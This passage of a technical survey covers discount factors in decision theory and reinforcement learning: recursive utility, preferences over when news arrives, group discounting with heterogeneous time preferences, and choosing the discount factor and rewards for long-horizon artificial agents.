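Stachurski and Zhang leave open what happens when the agent can influence its own discount factor. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* describes how to build models where this happens, in which the discount factor is a variable with its own equation, like income or wealth. Sargent and Stachurski extend the main results to this case when there are finitely many states and actions. Each policy has its own matrix, and they require every policy's matrix to have a spectral radius below one.

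Suppose the walker on the high path could also walk carefully, which reduces the chance of slipping from 50 to 10 per cent. The weight on staying up would then be 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 per attempt, and careful walking would have infinite value. A finite value for careless walking is not enough, because the agent would prefer to walk carefully. If the rewards for careful walking were negative, its value could be minus infinity, and the agent could avoid it. The condition still excludes this case, so it is stricter than some problems need.

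Checking every policy separately is impractical even for small problems, since twenty states with three actions each allow about 3.5 billion fixed policies. One shortcut, which Sargent and Stachurski set as an exercise, is to find a single matrix with spectral radius below one whose entries are at least as large as those for every action. Feinberg and Huang cite a general procedure by Eric Denardo that checks an equivalent condition, and the number of steps it takes grows only moderately with the number of states and actions.

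## What changes if the agent does not maximise expected utility over streams?

Meyer, Epstein and Pitis all derived the discount factor from the way expected utility ranks lotteries. Epstein's model treats lotteries over streams as the same if they differ only in when the agent learns the result. The model therefore doesn't cover agents that care when they learn the result even if they can't act on it.

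Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, describe a doctoral student about to leave for a month's holiday. The examiners have finished marking, and the student can learn the grade before leaving or after returning. Some people would want to know before they left and others would rather wait, and Chew and Epstein see nothing irrational in either preference. They expect timing to matter less if the student is waiting to hear which of two equally attractive jobs they will get.

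### Consistent preferences about when news arrives

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents that distinguish between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. No single utility function over streams, averaged by probability, represents the choices of such an agent. Chew and Epstein write the utility of consuming c now and facing a lottery next period as

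U = Φ(c, E[U′]),

where U′ is utility from the next period on and Φ increases with its second argument. The agent averages results that it will learn next period before applying Φ, and results that it learns now after applying it. If Φ is linear in E[U′], the order makes no difference, and the formula becomes Epstein's, v(c) + B(c)E[U′]. If Φ is convex in E[U′], the agent prefers to know early, and if Φ is concave, it prefers to know late.

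The agent that dislikes large jumps can prefer to learn its future later or sooner, depending on what it has today. This agent counts 90 per cent of the first ten units of a gap between present and future utility, and 10 per cent of the rest. Suppose it has 0 today, and a coin flip decides whether it gets 0 or 20 in every later period. If the flip happens next period, average future utility is 10 and the plan is worth 9. If the flip happens today, the agent gets a stream worth either 0 or 10, which averages 5, so it would rather wait. If it has 20 today, the plan is worth 11 if it waits and 15 if it learns now, so it would rather learn now.

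With this formula, the agent's ranking of next period's lotteries does not depend on what it has today, but its preference about timing varies. This combination does not arise with expected utility over streams. The agent keeps its plans, because improving the rest of the stream always raises U. However, it has no single discount factor, even for a given level of present consumption. With 0 today, an extra unit of future utility is worth 0.9 if future utility is below 10 and 0.1 if it is above.

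Chew and Epstein show why consistency alone doesn't lead to expected utility. Suppose the agent will prefer lottery p to lottery q next period, and let r be any other lottery. Consistency implies that it now prefers a coin flip between p and r to a coin flip between q and r, if the flip happens today. Otherwise it might regret its choice once the coin had landed. If the agent doesn't care when the flip happens, it must have the same preference when the flip happens next period. This is the independence condition for next period's lotteries, and together with continuity it gives expected utility. An agent that violates independence can still be consistent, but only if it cares when the flip happens.

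Timing is also different from the question of whether good periods come together. Duffie and Epstein (1992), in *Stochastic Differential Utility*, separate the two with three programmes:

- *One coin.* A single flip fixes consumption at a high or low level for good.
- *Many coins, early news.* A separate flip decides each period's consumption, and the agent learns all the results at the start.
- *Many coins, late news.* The flips are the same, but the agent learns each result only when its period arrives.

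An agent that maximises an expected discounted sum with a constant factor is indifferent between all three. With a variable factor, it may care whether its consumption depends on one coin toss or many, but not when it learns the results of the many tosses. With recursive utility in general, it may care about both.

### The Epstein–Zin formula

In 1989 Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed a recursive utility that economists now often use to study asset prices. Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005), in *Recursive Preferences*, build it from two parts. With γ for the constant factor, they are

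U = [(1 − γ)c^ρ + γM^ρ]^(1/ρ) and M = (E[U′^α])^(1/α).

Here M is the certainty equivalent of the future, the sure level of utility that the agent finds as good as the lottery it faces. The weight on the future is γ. The parameter ρ, which is below one, governs how willing the agent is to move consumption between dates, and economists call 1/(1 − ρ) the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. The parameter α governs the agent's attitude to risk, and 1 − α is its relative risk aversion. In an expected discounted sum, ρ and α must be the same number, although disliking risk and disliking consumption that varies over time seem to be different attitudes.

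For example, let γ = 0.9, ρ = 1/2 and α = −1, with consumption in thousands of pounds a year. The agent consumes 25 this period, and a coin flip decides whether it then gets 25 or 100 in every later period. The formula gives a constant stream of c the utility c, so future utility is either 25 or 100. If the flip happens next period, M is 2/(1/25 + 1/100) = 40, and

√U = 0.1 × √25 + 0.9 × √40 ≈ 6.19,

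so U is about 38.3. If the flip happens now, the agent has a stream worth 25 or one worth (0.5 + 9)² = 90.25. The certainty equivalent of those two is about 39.2, so the agent prefers to know now. Chew and Epstein measure such a preference by how much better the odds of a late flip would have to be. Here, a late flip would need about a 51.9 per cent chance of the higher income to match an even chance resolved now.

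To compare the formula with a discounted sum, write V for U^ρ. Then

V = (1 − γ)c^ρ + γ × (E[V′^(α/ρ)])^(ρ/α).

Without risk, the last term is γV′, and V is an ordinary discounted sum with a constant factor. With risk, γ multiplies a certainty equivalent, which equals the expected value only when α = ρ. In the example, setting α to 1/2 makes U about 52.6 whether the flip happens now or later.

According to Kubler, Selden and Wei's *Time Consistency, Temporal Resolution Indifference and the Separation of Time and Risk*, standard models can't in general separate attitudes to risk from attitudes to time while keeping both time consistency and indifference to when uncertainty is resolved. The paper also gives conditions under which all three hold in a common saving and investment problem, and reasonable departures from those conditions cause surprisingly little inconsistency.

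A constant γ below one also no longer guarantees impatience towards risky rewards. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether the agent gets 25 or 100 every period for ever. Before the flip, the agent must choose which of the two incomes would start a period late, with nothing in the first period. If it delays the lower income, the stream is worth 20.25 or 100, with a certainty equivalent of 33.7. If it delays the higher income, the stream is worth 25 or 81, with a certainty equivalent of 38.2. The agent therefore prefers to delay the higher income, because this leaves it better off if the flip goes badly. With α = ρ, it would have delayed the lower income. *Stochastic Impatience and the Separation of Time and Risk Preferences* (Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva, 2020) finds that Epstein–Zin preferences allow this kind of reversal at all commonly used parameter values.

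### Turning down a plan that is better in every state

The same agent can also reject a plan that it ranks higher whichever way a coin lands. Suppose a coin will be flipped next period. A thrifty plan gives 25 now and then 25 or 100 for ever, depending on the flip. A lavish plan gives 225 now and then 16 or 81 for ever, depending on the same flip.

| Plan | Utility of the stream after tails | Utility of the stream after heads | Utility of the plan before the flip |
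|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 25.0 | 90.3 | 38.3 |
| Lavish | 26.0 | 92.2 | 37.9 |

The agent chooses the thrifty plan, although the lavish plan gives a better stream in both cases. It judges risks in proportion to what it has in the future, so a lower future income makes a similar gamble look worse, even when higher consumption today more than makes up for it.

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, work out which recursive preferences avoid this. A monotone agent never ranks a plan lower if it finds the plan's stream at least as good in every state of the world. They prove that one can always rescale a monotone agent's utility so that

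U = u(c) + B(c) × M(U′),

with B(c) between zero and one. If B is constant, adding the same amount to every possible future utility must add that amount to M. If B varies, M must also scale, so that doubling every possible future utility doubles M.

The proof that the formula must be affine is long, but the reason M must behave this way is easier to see. Suppose two plans differ in present consumption but give streams of equal utility in every state. A monotone agent must be indifferent between them. If the discount factor is constant, the plans' future utilities differ by the same amount in every state, so their values of M must differ by exactly that amount. If one plan has a smaller factor, its future utilities must also be further apart across states to give the same spread after discounting, so M must also scale with them.

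This leaves two families among Kreps–Porteus preferences, according to *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014). One is Epstein's expected utility with a factor that may vary, where M is simply the expected value. The other is risk-sensitive utility, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 1995:

U = u(c) − (γ/k) × ln E[exp(−kU′)].

Here k measures risk aversion, and the factor γ is constant. The Epstein–Zin formula remains admissible only where it coincides with one of these, which happens when α = ρ or when the elasticity of substitution is one.

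To see why risk-sensitive utility needs a constant factor, let k = 0.5. An even chance of 5 or 10 then has a certainty equivalent of about 6.23, while an even chance of 10 or 20 has one of about 11.37, which is less than double. Suppose the agent's factor were 0.9 after one level of consumption and 0.45 after another. Multiplying the smaller gamble by 0.9 and the larger by 0.45 turns both into an even chance of 4.5 or 9. But the agent would value the smaller gamble at 5.61 today and the larger at only 5.12. It would therefore choose the smaller gamble even if a small bonus made the larger one better in every state.

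So a Kreps–Porteus agent that cares about timing must have a constant factor to be monotone. This is a new argument for constancy, because it doesn't rely on Independent Present, but it applies to few agents. An agent that maximises expected utility over streams can be monotone with a variable factor. So can an agent that gives the worse result of a coin flip a weight of 60 per cent instead of 50, since this rule respects both shifts and changes of scale. The general theorem of Bommier and colleagues therefore allows more than the two families.

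Kochov strengthens stationarity so that postponing all consumption by a period, without changing when the agent learns information, never changes how the agent ranks uncertain streams. Multiplying all the possible utilities by a positive constant must then multiply the agent's valuation by that constant, just as adding a constant to them adds it to the valuation. This excludes risk-sensitive utility, which required a constant discount factor, so the remaining agents may again have a variable one.

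It is also debatable whether rationality requires monotonicity. Rejecting an option that is better in every state looks like a mistake, but the table's middle columns show the value each stream would have if the agent had known its future from the start. Under either plan, the agent spends the first period not knowing. Someone who thinks living with uncertainty matters in itself can object that those columns leave it out. The agent also doesn't break its plan, because once the coin has landed, the thrifty plan has the better remainder either way (25 against 16, or 100 against 81). Consistency therefore doesn't imply monotonicity, which is an extra requirement.

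### Discounting and risk neutrality

Some axioms for discounting imply that an agent is risk-neutral. They apply to options that one can add together and multiply, such as uncertain cash flows, and can make utility a linear function of those flows. An agent that is indifferent between two options must then remain indifferent when the same third option is added to both.

Suppose the agent finds a bet that pays 100 pounds if a coin lands heads as good as a sure amount s. A bet that pays 100 pounds if the same coin lands tails is equally good by itself. Together, the two bets always pay exactly 100 pounds, so linearity requires that 100 pounds be as good as 2s, and s must be 50. Someone who dislikes risk would object to adding the two values, because the bet on tails is worth more to a person who already holds the bet on heads, since it cancels the risk.

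Sobel (2024) starts from four axioms, the most important of which is decomposition, and shows that risk neutrality also depends on the converse of decomposition. Without the converse, utility cannot be taken to be linear, and an agent can discount without being risk-neutral. Linear utility would still not make the discount factor constant, because a linear function can give each date any weight. Risk neutrality is also less surprising if the amounts in the streams are utilities instead of money, because every agent that maximises an expected discounted sum is neutral about risks to that sum.

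### Agents whose attitudes depend on the past

The formulas so far assume that the past doesn't affect how an agent weighs time or risk. Haskell drops this assumption for problems with a finite number of periods, again by merging equivalent histories. The result also covers agents that don't maximise expected utility.

Suppose an agent is more cautious for two periods after a loss. Over twenty periods there are more than a million possible patterns of losses, but the agent needs to remember only whether its latest loss came last period, two periods ago, or earlier or never. The agent is equally cautious in the first two cases, but they must stay separate because its caution will wear off sooner in the second. Its utility is recursive again once this memory is added to the state.

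The memory can affect discounting as well as caution. The agent might have a discount factor of 0.8 while it is cautious and 0.95 otherwise, and still carry out every plan. Under further conditions, Haskell separates the memory into one part for beliefs and attitudes to risk, and another for tastes, meaning present utility and time preference. Haskell's consistency axiom applies to plans with the same history and the same present consumption. It requires only that if the remainder of one plan is at least as good as the remainder of another in every next state, the first plan is at least as good overall.

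### What consistency supports without expected utility

Consistency comes closer to supporting the claim that the factor is the same at every date than to supporting the other three claims about a constant factor. An agent whose preferences are both consistent and time-invariant combines present and future by the same rule at every date. But that rule need not contain a discount factor, as the example of the agent that dislikes large jumps shows.

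Consistency doesn't imply that value adds up over periods. Epstein–Zin utility adds up for riskless streams only because its formula was chosen to have that property, and it generally doesn't add up for risky ones. Consistency also doesn't imply that the discount factor is the same in every state and after every action. Monotonicity implies this for risk-sensitive agents, but an agent can be consistent without being monotone.

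The claim that the factor is below one also needs separate support. Every factor is below one in Bommier and colleagues' theorem, but they assume continuity and bounded utility, much as Epstein did. The claim implies less without expected utility over streams, since an agent with γ = 0.9 may prefer to delay the better of two possible incomes.

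## Can one constant factor serve people who discount differently?

So far, each agent has had only their own preferences to satisfy, but many plans serve several people at once. A couple may share their savings, and a country's citizens may share its oil revenue. Each person's discount factor may be constant but differ from the others'.

Suppose two partners share everything, so each period's outcome has the same utility for both. One has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. They agree to count equally, so their joint weight on an outcome is the average of their separate weights.

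| Periods away | Patient partner's weight | Impatient partner's weight | Joint weight | Joint factor for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.359 | 0.87 |

The joint factor rises towards 0.9, because the impatient partner's weight soon falls almost to zero. If the couple is offered 10 now or 13.5 one period later, they take the 10, since the 13.5 is worth only 9.45. If both options are three periods further off, the 10 is worth 4.27 and the 13.5 about 4.85, so the couple plans to wait. In both cases the patient partner would wait and the impatient one would take the 10, so neither has changed their mind.

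Jackson and Yariv (2011) prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that this pattern appears whenever a group maximises a weighted sum of its members' discounted utilities and at least two members with positive weight have different discount factors. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ is 1/(1 + t), so a group of exponential discounters has the same weights as the hyperbolic agent.

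### Resetting the weights or carrying them forward

In period 3, the couple has to decide how much weight to give each partner. If it weights them equally again, the 13.5 is worth 9.45, so the couple takes the 10 and breaks its plan. It can instead multiply each partner's original weight by that partner's own discount factor once for every period that has passed. The weights are then 0.729 and 0.125, or 85 and 15 per cent of the total. This makes the 13.5 worth about 11.4, so the couple waits as planned.

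Millner and Heal prove that a group of this kind has no other options. If wᵢ is member i's initial weight, the group is time-consistent exactly when i's share of the total weight at date t is

wᵢγᵢᵗ / (w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …),

and time-invariant exactly when the shares never change. It can be both only if everyone who counts has the same factor.

Carrying the weights forward gives the patient partner 95 per cent of the total weight after five periods and 99.7 per cent after ten. As a result, in period 0 the couple takes 10 rather than wait for 13.5, but in period 3 it waits, although the two choices look identical. The partners can also have equal weight on only one date. For them to count equally in period 10, the patient one would have to start with less than 0.3 per cent of the weight.

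Whether resetting is a mistake depends on why the partners discount. Jackson and Yariv cite an estimate, based on Canadian couples, that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to survive about 50 per cent longer than him. Suppose neither partner has any pure time preference, and the factors of 0.9 and 0.5 are their chances of surviving each period. If both are alive in period 3, they have learned something that a careful plan would have allowed for from the start, by taking the 10 if both are alive and waiting if only the patient partner is. Counting both partners equally again is then consistent with the plan. If they discount because of pure time preference, they have learned nothing that could justify resetting.

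### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv also ask whether some other way of combining preferences would do better than a weighted sum. In their main theorem, all members receive the same stream, and each has a constant discount factor and a smooth, increasing utility function. The group ranks streams by a smooth collective utility function that respects unanimity, meaning that the group prefers one stream to another whenever all members do. Jackson and Yariv prove that if this function is also time-consistent in their sense, the group's discount factor must be that of one of its members. If no two members share a factor, that member is a dictator, whose ranking the group always adopts.

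A factor above both partners' own can be ruled out because it would overrule preferences they share. At 0.95, the couple would prefer 11 next period to 10 now, though both partners would rather have the 10. A factor between the partners' own, such as 0.7, can also overrule them both. Consider a change that adds 48 units of utility today, takes away 140 next period and adds 100 in the period after that. The impatient partner, with a factor of 0.5, values it at 48 − 70 + 25 = 3, and the patient partner, with a factor of 0.9, values it at 48 − 126 + 81 = 3. At 0.7 it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so the couple would turn down a change that both partners want. The example needs three periods because with only two, the couple could use the average factor without ever overruling a unanimous preference.

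Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" to mean stationarity together with an independence condition. Millner and Heal object that this assumes time invariance. The theorem shows that a group without a dictator can't have stationary preferences. It doesn't rule out a couple that carries its weights forward, and such a couple respects unanimity, listens to both partners and keeps its plans. Economists still often cite the stronger claim that a group without a dictator can't keep its plans. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), which models a firm whose shareholders discount differently, credits this claim to Millner and Heal, who wrote their paper to correct it.

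Voting does not produce a representative factor either. Jackson and Yariv give an example with three voters, whose factors are 0, 1/2 and 1. With convenient numbers, it looks like this:

| Stream over three periods | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 1/2 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

A majority prefers (11, 4, 16) to (10, 10, 10), and a majority prefers (12, 4, 13) to (11, 4, 16). But a majority also prefers (10, 10, 10) to (12, 4, 13), so the group's preferences form a cycle, and the voter with the middle discount factor does not decide the outcome.

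Jackson and Yariv also had laboratory subjects act as planners, choosing on behalf of groups. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and a group member with a discount factor of 0.9 received 1 cent for a blue token, 0.9 for a red one and 0.81 for a grey one. Three quarters of the planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent. But no planner had to carry out a plan, so Millner and Heal argue that the published version of the experiment tests only stationarity.

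### Weitzman's falling rate

The economist Martin Weitzman applied the same arithmetic to public projects in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), starting from uncertainty about future interest rates instead of disagreement. Suppose the rate will be either 1 or 7 per cent a year for the next century, with equal probability. A million pounds due in 100 years is worth about 370,000 pounds today at 1 per cent and about 1,150 at 7 per cent. The average is about 185,000, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7 per cent. Discounting at the average rate of 4 per cent would give only about 20,000. Weitzman argues that one should average the discount factors rather than the rates. As the delay grows, the scenarios with high rates contribute almost nothing to the average, and the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate.

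Three years later, Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, applied the method to the opinions of 2,160 economists about the right discount rate. Even if each economist believes the rate is constant, the spread of their answers makes the combined rate fall steeply over time. The effect can be very large. Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, estimated time preferences for 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculated the damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide separately for each person's preferences. The average of these results was six times the damage calculated from average preferences.

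The method depends on averaging present values. Averaging future values instead gives a rate that rises with delay. A pound invested for a century grows to about 2.70 pounds at 1 per cent and 868 pounds at 7 per cent. The average is about 435 pounds, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3 per cent. The two ways of averaging no longer conflict when they account for how much an extra pound is worth in each scenario, and models that do this can support a falling rate.

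Uncertainty about an interest rate also differs from disagreement about time preference. A planner who is unsure of the rate will learn more about it over time and can revise the plan for a good reason, like an agent that learns its risk of death. But no future observation will reveal which partner's pure time preference is correct. A government that averages people's preferences therefore still has to choose between resetting their weights and carrying them forward.

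### Pitis on combining objectives

The same problem can arise within one agent. Pitis considers an agent that must choose between work and play at every step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted total from play to the discounted total from work. Playing for ever is worth 1.00, working for ever 3.00, playing once and then working 3.20, and playing twice and then working 3.18. So the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the four plans.

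Pitis (2023) asks when one can avoid this. Each objective, and the combination, must satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and dynamic consistency. If two prospects are equally good under every objective, they must be equally good under the combination. The method must work for any set of individual preferences, and every objective must affect the result. The joint value is then a weighted sum of the separate values, with the same weights w₁ and w₂ in every state, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.

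These requirements conflict. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in value between two ways to continue after a given step, under the first and second objectives. The joint difference is w₁D₁ + w₂D₂ after the step and w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ before it. Consistency requires the earlier difference to equal the later one multiplied by some fixed γ. If the continuations differ only under the first objective, D₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁. If they differ only under the second, γ must equal γ₂. So both objectives must have the same factor. Letting the factors vary with the state and action doesn't help, because the argument applies to each step separately.

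Pitis's remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step, so that the weights depend on history. After one step of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has a weight of 0.9. Working from then on is worth 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 2.68, so the agent starts working. It has to remember only one extra number for each objective.

The axioms fix the ratio of the weights but not the joint discount factor, and Pitis leaves open how to choose it. If the factor is a constant 0.9, the reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play shrinks to five-ninths of its previous size at every step. A single constant factor can therefore serve both objectives, but only if the rewards can depend on what has already happened.

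Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study an agent that maximises the total discounted reward of several people. In their example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. In any year they can instead pay 1 million each to expand it, after which each earns 6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

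| Years before expanding | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to wait exactly two years. If the owners reconsidered every year with equal weights, they would always plan to expand in two years and never do it. To avoid this, the agent must count the years. Expanding with a one-in-four chance each year needs no memory, but is worth only about 13.67. Bahmani and colleagues prove that a step counter is always enough, and that after some number of steps the best plan follows the most patient person's preferences and uses the others' only to break ties. Finding this plan is also computationally easier than finding the best plan without memory, unless some of the discount factors are extremely close together.

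### Does a group have to meet the standards for one agent?

A couple is arguably not an agent, so it isn't obvious that its joint choices must be consistent just because each partner is. But if the couple resets its weights without foreseeing it, the money pump that works on the hyperbolic agent also works on the couple and leaves both partners worse off. Other inconsistencies don't hurt everyone involved. When the hotel's owners keep putting off the expansion, Bob gets the outcome he likes best, and only Alice has a complaint.

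The reply works better against time invariance. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune at sixty and receive equal shares. Ten years later Ada has spent far more of hers. A planner who reset the weights then would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada, which most people would find unfair. Suppose Ada's factor is 0.5 and Bertha's is 0.9, their savings earn no interest, and utility is the logarithm of spending. Ada then spends half of what she has left each year, and Bertha spends a tenth. After three years Bertha owns 85 per cent of the remaining money, which is exactly her weight if the planner carries the original weights forward, so her growing influence reflects what she has saved. The planner has a reason to treat the two dates differently, because by the later date Ada has already spent more than Bertha.

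This defence is weaker when the partners share everything, because the patient one hasn't given up anything that the other received. Millner and Heal note that carrying weights forward is equivalent to giving each person's lifetime utility a constant weight, but those lifetime utilities are discounted from the starting date. When period 3 arrives, the impatient partner cares about it as much as they cared about period 0 at the time, yet it counts for only an eighth as much. A partner could reasonably ask why the earlier preferences should decide.

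The question is harder to dismiss when the group's membership changes. In another of Millner and Heal's examples, a nation finds enough oil to last for generations, and its living citizens decide each year how much to extract. Millner and Heal expect each generation to give weight to its own members' views, so they consider time invariance the more realistic description, though they do not claim that it is the right standard. Pitis, however, argues that a generation should not be stuck with its ancestors' preferences, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. After each step, the new weights combine the weights carried forward, with share η, and fresh ones, with share 1 − η. For the agent that works and plays, with η = 0.9 and a joint factor of 0.9, the weight on play settles at a fifth of the weight on work instead of shrinking to zero.

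Pitis tests the compromise on an agent that gradually comes to value playing only once every ten steps. With η = 1, the agent plays once and then works forever, which takes no account of its new preferences and is worth 3.20 by its original ones. With η = 0, it plays for five steps before settling into the new pattern, and the value by the original preferences falls to 2.64. With η = 0.9, it plays once, works for fourteen steps and then plays every tenth step, for a value of 3.11. This is only slightly below 3.20 because the original preferences put so little weight on the distant future.

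## How should rewards be designed for agents with long horizons?

Choosing the discount factor γ for an artificial agent is difficult because γ both reflects how much the designer cares about later rewards and affects how easily the agent learns. According to Rawat, economists treat the factor as part of a person's preferences, while people who train agents often treat it as a setting to tune.

Besides keeping totals finite, a discount factor γ below one guarantees that algorithms based on the Bellman equation converge when rewards are bounded, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Each round multiplies the largest error in the estimated values by at most γ, so cutting the error to a hundredth can take 44 rounds at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. *Decoupling Time and Risk* adds that training becomes slow and unstable when γ is close to one.

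These are reasons for a low factor, but an agent with a long horizon needs a high one. A reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 0.00004 at γ = 0.99 and 0.37 at γ = 0.999. High factors also have to be set precisely, because raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a perpetual reward by 11 per cent.

A maintenance problem from Rawat's survey shows how a discount factor chosen for convenience can change the goal. An engine is either fresh or worn. Running a fresh engine earns 1 per period and wears it out half the time. Running a worn engine earns 0.2 per period, and the engine stays worn. Replacing an engine takes one period, gives a reward of −0.5 and provides a fresh one. At γ = 0.9, the best policy is to replace the engine whenever it is worn, which earns an average of 0.5 per period in the long run. If γ is below about 0.61, the best policy is never to replace it, and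 the long-run average falls to 0.2. A designer who picked γ = 0.6 to speed up training would therefore get an agent that never replaces its engine.

The discount factor also depends on the length of a time step. Suppose a robot acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99. A reward ten seconds away then has a weight of 0.37. If an engineer speeds the robot up to fifty actions a second and doesn't change γ, that weight drops to 0.007. To keep the same preferences, the engineer has to raise γ to about 0.998, the fifth root of 0.99, and divide any per-step reward for continuous work by five.

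### Any factor can produce the best policy

A designer might hope to choose γ for easy learning and then adjust the rewards to compensate. Pitis proves that this is possible in one sense. Take any agent that satisfies the seven axioms and has a best policy that depends only on the current state. For every γ from zero up to but not including one, there is exactly one reward function that gives each state, and each action in it, the agent's true utility under the best behaviour from then on. Pitis calls the result the optimizing MDP. Its reward is

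R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γ × E[U\*(s′)],

where U\*(s,a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and U\*(s′) is the best achievable utility from the next state. The Bellman equation adds γ × E[U\*(s′)] back to the reward, which leaves U\*(s,a). The model therefore ranks the actions in each state correctly, whatever γ is.

The formula isn't a practical recipe, because a designer who already knows U\* has solved the problem. It also guarantees the right values only for the best behaviour. Suppose the true preferences in the engine problem have γ = 0.9, and a designer builds the optimizing MDP with γ = 0.2. Starting from a worn engine, three policies have these values:

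| Policy | True value | Value in the optimizing MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the engine only when it is worn | 4.31 | 4.31 |
| Never replace it | 2.00 | 4.02 |
| Replace it every period | −5.00 | 4.05 |

The optimizing MDP preserves the value of the best policy but reverses the order of the other two. Replacing the engine every period is very bad under the true preferences, but in the optimizing MDP it is slightly better than never replacing it.

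We can see why by measuring a mistake as how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state, assuming perfect behaviour afterwards. Keeping a worn engine is a mistake of 0.23, and replacing a fresh one is a mistake of 1.03. These sizes are the same in both models, but the models weight later mistakes differently. An agent that never replaces its engine makes the small mistake from the first period on. An agent that always replaces it acts correctly in the first period and then makes the large mistake in every later one, but a factor of 0.2 gives those later mistakes little weight. Pitis's cliff example works the same way. Each step of delay is a mistake of 10 on either path, but the true factors make the total loss 20 on the high path and 80 on the middle one.

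This reversal would not affect an agent that is certain to find the best policy. But training moves through imperfect policies and usually ends with one, and Pitis suggests that general-purpose preferences may be so complex that every intelligent agent falls short of the optimum. A low discount factor also brings the policies' values closer together. In the engine table, the best and worst policies differ by 9.31 in true value but by only 0.29 in the optimizing MDP, so an error of 0.3 in estimating a policy's value could hide the difference.

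The theorem also limits what one can learn by watching an expert. For every γ, some reward explains the expert's best behaviour, so one can't tell from that behaviour alone which γ is right. One would also need to know how the expert ranks inferior policies.

Pitis proposes two ways to avoid the problem. A designer can give the agent a variable discount factor along with the reward. Alternatively, the agent can first choose among goals and then use a separate MDP to pursue the chosen one, since people may find it easier to rank goals accurately than to rank every detailed course of action.

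### When a reward can express a goal

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, according to which we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what this requires. In their setting, a person ranks lotteries over finite histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. Their theorem states that five conditions on this ranking hold if and only if expected utility represents it and each transition t has a reward r(t) and a factor γ(t) between zero and one such that

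u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h that follows, with an empty history worth zero. A transition here is one observation together with one action. The reward therefore depends only on the latest experience, and it is unique apart from its unit.

Four of the conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. The fifth, Temporal γ-Indifference, introduces the discount factor through the same gamble that was used to measure Epstein's factor. In this gamble, a delay consisting of the transition t occurs with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)). The person gets one of two futures if the delay occurs and the other if it does not, and must be indifferent to which future comes with the delay.

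A designer can use the theorem to find which reward goes with a given set of discount factors, but not to choose the factors. The fifth condition includes the upper limit of one on the factors, whereas Meyer and Epstein derived their limit from bounded utility. Without the limit, and given the other four conditions, the fifth is equivalent to Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's memorylessness axiom.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding a transition's reward and discount factor from someone's preferences. The reward is the utility of the transition on its own. The discount factor is the utility added by a second occurrence, divided by the reward. If one shift of work has a utility of 10 and two in a row have a utility of 19, the factor is 9/10, or 0.9. This calculation fails when the reward is zero, because it would divide by zero.

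Some common goals violate the conditions. For example, a company may want its delivery robot to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping expected damage to at most 1. It prefers a plan with 5 deliveries and damage of 1 to a plan with 10 deliveries and damage of 2, which breaks the limit. But if a coin flip decides whether the robot carries out its plan or stays at home, expected damage falls to 0.5 and 1. Both plans then meet the limit, so the company prefers the one with more deliveries. This reversal violates independence, and no reward can express it. A reward can express a different goal, in which the company states how many deliveries it would give up to prevent one unit of damage.

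### Factors tied to events and average reward

The varying discount factor in this theorem comes from the computer scientist Martha White, who proposed in 2017 that designers specify tasks with a factor for each transition. One formula then covers both tasks that end and tasks that continue. For a warehouse robot that should treat every shift as a separate job, the factor can be 1 during a shift and 0 at the handover. If later shifts should count, but a little less than the current one, the handover factor can be 0.95.

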